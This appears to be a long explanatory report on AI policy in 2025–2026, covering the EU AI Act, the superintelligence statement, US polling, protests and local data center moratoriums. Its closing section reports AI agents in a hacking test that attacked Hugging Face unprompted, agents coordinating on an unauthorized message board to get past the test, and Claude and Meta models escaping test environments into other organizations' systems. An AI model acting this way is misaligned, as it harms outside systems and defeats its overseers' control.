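The European Union went further than any American state. The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Every developer of such a model has to document how it works, publish a summary of the data used to train it and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is between the two thresholds. Developers of models that pose systemic risk also have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

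The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines than California's SB 53. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with revenue of €20 billion is €600 million. But like SB 53, the Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get permission before releasing them.

These rules nearly failed in late 2023, when the governments of France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves, partly to protect young European companies such as France's Mistral. The other governments and the European Parliament kept binding rules in the final compromise. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how to comply with the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta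 refused.

The same month, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone major parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused at first, but in November 2025 it proposed to delay the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that helps choose employees, grade students or decide who gets a loan. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which was true, but it was also under pressure from European industry and from the Trump administration, which treated EU technology rules as a trade barrier.

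In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments agreed to move the main deadline for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. The deal left the rules for general-purpose AI on their original schedule, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

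Tran calls the Act a "diluted compromise" and blames lobbying, reluctant governments and American trade pressure. That describes the high-risk rules reasonably well, which thousands of ordinary European companies would have had to follow. It fits the general-purpose rules less well, because they apply to a small number of developers, most of them foreign, and fewer European companies had a reason to fight them.

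### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, while Congress was still arguing about whether states could regulate AI, the Future of Life Institute made a much more radical demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence," meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until there was "strong public buy-in."

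The organizers had learned from the pause letter of 2023, whose deadline laboratories had ignored. The new statement is one sentence long, sets no deadline, and concerns a technology that no company was yet selling. Its signers included Hinton, along with Bengio and Russell, who had signed the pause letter. People who rarely agree also signed, among them Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The number of signatures later passed 100,000. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the sentence about extinction, but they did not sign this one, which would have restricted their own work.

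No government adopted the prohibition in the months that followed, and the US order against state AI laws came seven weeks after the statement. The statement did not include a bill that a supportive official could introduce, name a legislature or agency that should impose the ban, or explain how an inspector would recognize a project that was about to produce superintelligence.

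## What the public thinks of AI and how much it cares

The superintelligence statement calls for "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds such a system. American polls suggest that this would not come soon. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Far fewer Americans rank AI among the issues that matter most to their vote.

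### Why similar polls gave different answers

| Poll | Interviews (2026) | Sample and margin of error | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Sept. 24–27 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Whether AI companies "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated," slow down on the same condition, keep their pace or go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
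| The Economist/YouGov | Oct. 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Whether AI technology in the US "is developing too fast, not developing fast enough," or about right | 64% too fast |
| Fox News | Jan. 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly, too slowly," or about right | 59% too quickly |
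| CBS News/YouGov | Sept. 16–18 | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research: stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 12% stop, 43% slow down |

The largest gap is the 22 points between Quinnipiac and CBS. Both asked what companies should do and offered four choices, and the interviews were about a week apart. Chance cannot explain a gap this large, because the polls' margins of error, 3.5 and 2.5 points, give a margin of about 4.3 points for the difference between them (√(3.5² + 2.5²)).

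The wording probably explains much of the 22-point gap. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop or slow down until someone had evaluated the systems' safety, while the CBS options gave no reason or end point for stopping. Someone who would reject a permanent halt might accept a pause for a safety check. The answers fit this explanation, because nearly the same share chose "slow down" in both polls and "stop" accounts for 18 of the 22 points. But Quinnipiac also specified "powerful" systems and interviewed people by telephone, whereas YouGov works online. Isolating the effect of the wording would require giving each version to a random half of one sample.

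In two YouGov polls conducted about two weeks apart, 71% of respondents told the Economist poll that AI is advancing too quickly, and 55% told the CBS poll that American companies should slow down. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps out of fear that China would not.

Fox asked about the use of AI, not its development, and did so in January, before AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organizations' systems later that year. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who say so at 63%, with 16% choosing "not sure."

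The wording of a question can also push people toward caution. In December 2025, *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the US ahead of countries like China. Groups that favor regulation tend to find similarly high support for caution. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. According to Common Dreams, the polling firm Data for Progress found that more than two thirds of likely voters supported a proposal in Congress to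 pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

The overall direction of opinion doesn't depend on such choices. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that asked for a general view of AI, and all five had more negative answers than positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In a Quinnipiac poll from March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the opposite. The comparison excluded polls of volunteers, including YouGov's, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel.

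### What people worry about

Americans agree most that the government should keep AI under human control and protect workers. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called each goal extremely or very important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which has been President Trump's main argument against slowing down.

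In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when they had to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Three quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

People worry more about other people losing their jobs to AI than about losing their own. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier but far below the share who want the government to protect workers. Younger adults view AI more negatively than older ones. In a survey early in the year by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 53% of adults under 30 rated AI negatively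 and 9% positively, compared with 32% and 21% of those aged 65 and over. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) also found concern rising among the young.

Electricity bills are an issue in the AI debate mainly because of data centers, which 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents did not want in their community. These polls provide less information about public views on children's safety.

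General concern about AI has hardly changed since the first wave of chatbots. When Pew first asked in 2021, worried Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Nearly all of that change had happened by 2023, when 52% were already more concerned than excited. Expectations about AI's effect on daily life worsened for longer. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 55% expected more harm than good, up 11 points from April 2025. The September figure was about the same, at 53%.

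Americans also used AI more over the year to March. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Heavy users in the Annenberg survey were less negative about AI than other respondents, but more of them still rated it negatively (34%) than positively (23%).

### Why agreement puts little pressure on legislators

In an October 2026 AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, 35% named AI as one of the issues most important to their vote (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). More named the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). Respondents could name several issues, so the 35% includes many people for whom AI mattered much less than another issue.

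AI ranks lower in polls that ask stricter questions. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. AI came last on a list of 13 issues, although half of them said it was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress. The result is more believable because his group would have preferred a higher ranking.

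In a Gallup poll that asked about data centers rather than AI in general, 30% of registered voters called data center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 50% each for the economy and health care (Khatib, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*, 2026). On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

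The growth in AI's salience since 2023 is harder to measure. A third of adults now count AI among their most important voting issues, probably more than when ChatGPT was new. But the 2024 polls on SB 1047 measured only people's opinions, not how much they cared about the issue, so they offer no baseline.

A simple calculation shows why a legislator might ignore a 64% majority. Let N be the number of voters in a district, a the share who would switch to her opponent if she voted against slowing AI, and b the share who would switch if she voted for it. Each switch costs her one vote and gives her opponent one, so by voting against a slowdown she worsens her margin by

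2 × N × (a − b)

As an invented example, suppose 300,000 people vote, a is 1% and b is 0.3%. Her margin shrinks by 4,200 votes, or 1.4 percentage points, which matters only in a close race. The formula does not use the 64%. If a super PAC would spend heavily against her for supporting a slowdown, she might reasonably fear the advertisements more than the lost votes.

Voters who do care about AI also lack an obvious way to show it. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party would handle AI better, so most have little reason to switch parties over it. They disagree about the remedy too. In the CBS poll, more than three times as many people wanted to slow AI development as wanted to stop it, and Balara found little agreement on who should regulate AI. A milder demand has the broadest support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favored making companies meet independent safety standards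 even if that slowed development. A legislator could satisfy many of these people with a modest law, and the thermostatic model predicts that they would then ask for less.

### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Republicans were more worried than Democrats when Pew first asked about AI in 2021. By June 2026 the order had reversed, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. The gap is wider on the pace of AI. The table shows the share in each party who said that AI was moving too fast or, in the CBS poll, that companies should slow down or stop.

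| Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 64% | 54% | 10 |
| The Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 82% | 59% | 23 |

The two Economist polls are the best comparison because their questions were nearly the same. Between the earlier poll (YouGov, 2026) and the October one, agreement rose by 11 points among Democrats and fell by 7 among Republicans. In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, Trump rejected the idea, and Democratic candidates began to attack him for it. This dispute is a likely cause, because voters often adopt the position of politicians they trust. But the October poll covered only registered voters, which may account for some of the change.

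The parties also differ on how serious the danger is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September. They still agree on some goals. Most people in both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers were important, and the AI Policy Institute found a gap of only five points between the parties on the off switch.

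So far the partisan division is mainly over whether to slow AI development. It could make AI matter more to voters by giving one party a reason to campaign on it, but would also make it harder to rebuild the alliance of Republicans and Democrats that defeated the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025.

### How other countries differ

Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But people in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to be more afraid of the future, which suggests that familiarity alone does not reassure people. Gallup called this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

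People who feel positive about AI can still fear specific effects. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), which reports a Pew survey of 37 countries, found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality alongside a mixture of concern and excitement. In Britain, 72% of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

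### What street protest adds to the polls

Protest is a better sign than polling of how strongly people feel, because joining a march takes most of a day and answering a pollster takes a few minutes. By this measure, few people feel strongly enough about AI to act.

In early 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug organized a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants a pause in the development of frontier AI. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had started it a few months before the march. About 300 people attended at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The march was the largest AI protest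 in Britain up to then. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

About 15,000 people protested against nuclear power at Shoreham in 1979, fifty times as many as joined the London march at its peak. Protests against AI have continued, including one outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco in September 2026. A small group also demonstrated at New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

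Some activists have tried to make up for small numbers with personal sacrifice. In 2025 a handful of people went on hunger strike in the San Francisco area, Britain and India. One of them, Michael Trazzi, fasted for a week outside DeepMind's offices because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that the strikers addressed their demands to the companies, not to governments. The companies had the power to grant those demands, but they also had the same competitive reasons to refuse as the laboratories had in 2023.

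The London marchers came for different reasons. Illustrators objected that AI companies were copying their work, others talked about data centers and water, and a few feared extinction. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told them they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down." A similarly broad coalition helped European opponents of GM food, but its members could all support labeling, which officials knew how to require. By contrast, Pull the Plug and PauseAI want different things from government, and a musician at the march preferred a third policy, licensing only legitimate uses of AI.

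### Whether small protests work

Most of the evidence on small protests comes from other movements. Social Change Lab, an organization that studies protest, examined Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said its direct action had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the group with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect.

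Such cases are hard to interpret because other things were happening too. British energy prices were rising steeply, which would have drawn attention to insulation anyway. The economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) used the weather to get around this problem. On April 15, 2009, Tea Party groups held rallies against taxes and government spending across the United States. Areas with dry weather had larger rallies and, in the 2010 elections, more Republican votes than otherwise similar areas with rain. This is strong evidence that turnout at a protest can affect an election. But the Tea Party had a national network and a major party ready to adopt its demands, which AI protesters lack.

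A radical flank can also harm its own movement. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat an activist had allegedly made. The protest groups Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's report on AI, warns that violence can make a whole movement seem "tarnished."

Some people who worry about advanced AI oppose a mass movement even if it stays peaceful. The writer Anton Leicht expects simplistic slogans to dominate it and lead to unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, cites the dispute over data centers' water use, in which the two sides can hardly agree on the facts. Rogers thinks such critics underestimate the public, but she accepts that a movement needs a shared goal and is unsure whether the different groups could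 settle on one.

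## Local opposition to data centers and its effect on AI investment

Street protests against AI have been small, but local opposition to data centers has been larger. A data center is a warehouse of computers, and companies use the largest new ones to train and run AI models. It needs land, a lot of electricity, often water for cooling, and permits for most of these. Town councils and county commissioners, who are accountable to local residents, control many of the permits.

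Residents who worry about AI have no say in what OpenAI trains next, but they can speak against a rezoning at a council meeting. As with nuclear reactors, opponents may be able to stop a project by blocking a single approval. In May 2026, commissioners in Hill County, a small county outside Dallas, approved a one-year moratorium on new data centers and energy storage projects after hours of hostile testimony, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Several builders had approached the county in the preceding weeks, and one commissioner, Jim Holcomb, said they were "coming faster than we can keep up with."

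Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active groups opposing data centers rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. By summer there were 843, in every state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). One petition against a proposed project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in a single quarter. Signing a petition is much easier than marching, but few campaigns against AI itself have reached so many people.

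### What the opponents object to

The most common political argument against data centers is that they raise other customers' electricity bills. A large new customer may need new power lines, substations and even power plants. Unless regulators assign those costs to the data center, the utility can spread them across all customers' rates. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," resident Lorraine McAvoy complained in an interview that Fortune quoted.

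Other residents object to noise, the loss of farmland, or the water that cooling systems use. Developers have responded with closed-loop systems that reuse water, but critics say that even efficient cooling can strain local supplies at a large enough site. Tax breaks also cause disputes, as do the nondisclosure agreements that some developers have asked local officials to sign before discussing a project.

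Two governors from different parties gave similar reasons for restricting data centers. Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," as King (2026) reported in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. Industrial Info Resources' *Texas Governor Pauses New Data Centers Mirroring Growing US Skepticism* lists five goals set by Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, none of which concerns what AI might do. He wanted data centers to pay for their own infrastructure, reuse water, lower Texans' power costs, leave residential neighborhoods undisturbed and stop relying on public incentives.

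Dislike of AI probably makes people less willing to put up with the noise and cost, but its effect is hard to measure separately. The 72% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they did not want a data center nearby could have objected for any of these reasons. The difference matters because most of the complaints can be remedied without stopping construction, while someone who opposes AI itself would still object to a quiet data center that paid all its own bills. New Jersey adopted one such remedy in July 2026, when it passed laws that include a separate process for setting data centers' electricity rates, according to an advocacy release, readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026).

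### From county pauses to state ones

A tracker run by the newsletter Interconnected listed 55 active local data center moratoriums in April 2026 and 183 by early August (*Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble*). Many places acted before anyone had proposed a project. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause because developers had approached neighboring towns (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Independence County, Arkansas, citing its limited water supply, passed a moratorium that runs through 2031.

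State legislators also filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in Congress to halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until federal safeguards were in place. Unlike most local measures, the bill was explicitly about AI's effects on society, but it had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

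Maine's legislature passed a statewide data center moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She objected that it did not exempt a project that "enjoys strong local support from its host community and region," according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*.

The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026. (A megawatt, or MW, is a unit of power, and the largest AI sites need 1,000 or more.)

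| Measure (2026) | What it would pause or did pause | What it left alone | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, March | Construction of new AI data centers nationwide | Existing data centers | Not passed |
| Maine bill, April | New data centers above 20 MW, until November 2027 | Smaller data centers | Vetoed |
| New York bill, June | State environmental permits for data centers of 20 MW or more, for one year | Projects already under construction | Passed, awaiting the governor |
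| New York executive order, July | Discretionary state environmental permits at 50 MW or more | Local permits, completed applications, and sites mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or some research | In force |
| Texas grid order, August | New data center connections to the state's main grid, during an audit | Existing data centers and projects on other grids | Audit finished |
| Texas permit order, September | State environmental permits for data centers | Some types of approval, in practice | Ended in November |

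New York's data center bill was a compromise, as advocates had wanted a three-year moratorium, WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported. The Senate passed it 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers.

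Hochul did not sign it. On July 14 she issued an executive order with a higher threshold, so a 40-megawatt project that the bill would have paused could go ahead. Her staff called the bill complicated and the order the fastest way to act, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains. (Some news reports wrongly said that she had signed the bill.)

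The pause lasts until a state agency finishes studying how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. The order has no end date, though news reports described the pause as lasting a year and Hochul gave a similar estimate. Projects of any size can proceed if they need only local permits, which Davis Wright Tremaine expected to matter a great deal to developers in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reports that legislators rallied on December 2 to press Hochul for the stricter bill, which was on its way to her desk.

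Texas was the bigger surprise because developers had gone there for its light regulation. On August 3, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to join the ERCOT grid, which serves most of the state, and stopped new approvals until the audit was done. Requests to connect new demand had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Abbott's data center construction pause will take 'several months'* reported that the audit held up 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers.

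On September 21, six weeks before an election he lost, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. The state's environmental regulator did not fully comply. Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* that two watchdog groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The agency then suspended stormwater approvals but apparently kept processing air permits, Larned (2026) reported in *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*.

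The Texas regulator had resumed its reviews by November 17, according to Foxhall's *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The permit pause had lasted at most 57 days. Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) adds that the regulator had already approved a major permit for SpaceX and that the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a new moratorium in January.

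*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that most governors and state lawmakers hesitated to copy New York. But Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked her state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. Memphis considered a one-year moratorium but chose a shorter pause.

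A moratorium on data centers gives officials time to write permanent rules. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that moratoriums work only if governments use that time to gather data and make developers' plans more transparent. Otherwise, the same projects come back when the moratorium ends.

### Why two counts of the damage disagree

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks disputes over data centers and adds up the announced value of the projects that local opponents have blocked or delayed. It counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and 45 worth $68 billion in the second. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026).

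A few very large projects can change these totals a lot. S&P Global reported that 20 projects accounted for an estimated $100 billion in the second quarter of 2025, or about $5 billion each. The average in early 2026 was about $1.7 billion. The drop from $130 billion to $68 billion is therefore weak evidence that opposition was fading, especially since the number of groups did not fall.

The totals also combine canceled projects with delayed ones, which people often overlook. Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, says in its blog post *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* that more than 75 projects "have been killed" in 2026, but many of the projects in Data Center Watch's count may still open.

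SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction, tracks more than 5,000 sites using permits, property records and satellite images, according to its *Datacenter Industry Model*. For each project in a place with a moratorium, it checked whether the moratorium covered the site, whether the developer still needed the paused permit, and whether the pause would last long enough to matter.

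Usually the answer to at least one of these was no. Of about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums, SemiAnalysis expected delays to only about 2.3 gigawatts, or 11%, in three projects. It expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. At that pace, the time needed to build the delayed capacity is

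2.3 ÷ 38 × 52 weeks ≈ 3.1 weeks

This does not mean that every data center will open three weeks late. Most will be unaffected, and three projects may be very late.

Dollar and gigawatt counts are hard to compare because announced values may or may not include the AI chips. A gigawatt of data center costs roughly $10 billion for the building and its power equipment, and perhaps $50 billion with the chips. Data Center Watch's $130 billion would therefore be about 13 gigawatts without chips or 2.6 gigawatts with them, so the two counts could be far apart or fairly close.

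The two estimates also cover different kinds of opposition. Data Center Watch's total includes projects whose developers withdrew after a hostile hearing, or lost a rezoning vote or a lawsuit, even if the town never passed a moratorium. SemiAnalysis counted only the effects of moratoriums, and it left out the Texas permit pause, which covered far more projects than any county moratorium. Its figure is therefore a low estimate of what all opposition had delayed by October.

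Timing also explains part of the gap. Most sites due to open in 2027 were probably well advanced by 2026, with land, permits and power contracts already in place. Opponents have a better chance of stopping early-stage proposals, many of which would not have opened until 2028 or later. If so, current opposition would hardly affect the 2027 figure but could reduce construction a few years later.

SemiAnalysis better measures how much computing power AI companies will lose in the near future. Data Center Watch has better evidence on how hard it has become to get a new site approved. It found that opponents blocked or delayed projects equal to more than half of the large developments it began tracking in the second quarter. Neither count measures how much capacity developers replaced elsewhere. Both organizations sell their detailed data, so outsiders can't easily check the project lists.

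### Opposition or missing equipment

Data centers were running late before most of the moratoriums existed. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) cites a study by the energy research firm Sightline Climate, which found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were delayed. For 2026, Sightline counted 140 planned projects with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts and expected 30% to 50% of them to be delayed. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) attributes the delays to limited power, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. Sightline knew of only nine cancellations.

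By April, retellings of these forecasts had become more dramatic. News outlets ran headlines that up to half of the US data centers planned for 2026 might be delayed or canceled, and some people mentioned only cancellations. SemiAnalysis replied that over six months it had changed its end-of-2026 forecast by only about 1% for sites that the largest technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that developers build to rent out.

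Equipment is the more basic constraint. A contractor told Construction Dive (2026) that electrical gear often takes 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive, and that a finished building cannot operate without it. Semafor's *US data centers sit dark as electrification lags* (2025) describes a facility in Nvidia's home town in California that had waited six years for power.

A moratorium and an equipment shortage may overlap, so a list of late projects can't show how much of the delay opposition caused. Suppose equipment takes 60 weeks to arrive and a county pauses permits for 26. If the developer orders the equipment at the start of the pause, the wait is 60 weeks, and the moratorium adds nothing. If the developer's lender won't pay for equipment until the county grants the permit, the wait is 86 weeks, and opposition is responsible for 26 of them. The shortages also make SemiAnalysis's forecast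 of 38 gigawatts uncertain. If only 16 gigawatts opened in 2027, the 2.3 delayed gigawatts would equal seven and a half weeks of construction.

### Whether investors responded

There is no sign that total spending is falling. The largest technology companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in data centers in 2026, according to TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026). Construction Dive reported that the number of planned US projects roughly tripled between March and August. Some of that increase probably comes from better tracking, because the database behind those figures also shows the number of operating data centers more than doubling in the same five months, much faster than anyone could have built them.

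Total spending on data centers could rise even as local opposition slowed construction, because a company that has to build its own power plant or pay for a new substation spends more for the same computing power. High spending therefore does not prove that opposition was harmless.

Microsoft acknowledged the risk in an October 2025 securities filing, listing community opposition and local moratoriums among the factors that could delay its construction. Such lists are meant to be long, because companies can be sued over a risk they failed to mention, but local opposition had become specific enough for Microsoft's lawyers to name it.

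After the Texas order, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) gave lenders a similar warning, telling them to check whether their contracts let a party withdraw or claim extra time because of a change in law or an event outside its control. In *Texas' 474GW Data Centre Ramp up in Doubt* (2026), the firm also raised the question of whether lenders' collateral was still secure. A half-built data center without a grid connection is worth much less than a finished one. This is evidence that the pause worried people who finance construction, but not that interest rates or insurance premiums rose.

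Some developers welcomed the Texas audit. Haynes Strader of Skybox Datacenters said he "could not agree more strongly" with it because he expected it to favor established companies over speculators, according to CRE Daily's *Texas Data Center Pause Splits Developer Opinion*. He had reason to think there were many speculators, since the data centers waiting to join the Texas grid would have used about 427 gigawatts, eleven times what SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027. If the pause removes projects that nobody was going to build, it could speed up the rest.

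Companies have responded most clearly to opponents' concerns about power costs. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centers would not raise other customers' bills, and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. In March several of the largest AI and cloud companies signed a White House pledge to cover the cost of the power they need.

These promises cost the companies little. A one-gigawatt data center running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs its owner about $88 million a year. That is less than 0.2% of the $50 billion it might cost to build and equip the site. The pledges are voluntary, but even binding pledges would do little to slow construction, and they would address the complaint politicians in both parties mention most.

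Developers can also build elsewhere, and a data center is much easier to site in another place than a power plant that has to serve local customers. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center just across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. The moratorium did not apply to Google's site. On a larger scale, Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, and developers built many in the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor instead. Singapore began accepting applications again in 2022.

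It is less clear that American opposition is driving AI data centers abroad. Iceotope argues in a post that the investment moves elsewhere instead of disappearing, but the company sells cooling systems and can supply data centers wherever they are built. Data centers can also face opposition overseas. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, found moratoriums in many parts of the world, and Data Center Watch has begun tracking opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

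## The 2026 call to slow AI and the political response

Opponents of data centers could complain to a county commission, but no American agency issues permits for training an AI model. So when the head of a leading AI company called for slower development in September 2026, he had to persuade his competitors, Congress and the president.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated, and the Washington Examiner reported its findings in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR found that about 700 agents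 had taken part over six days, rather than the one or two previously believed. Some 1,200 agents also traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, looking for a way to get past the test.

Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment.

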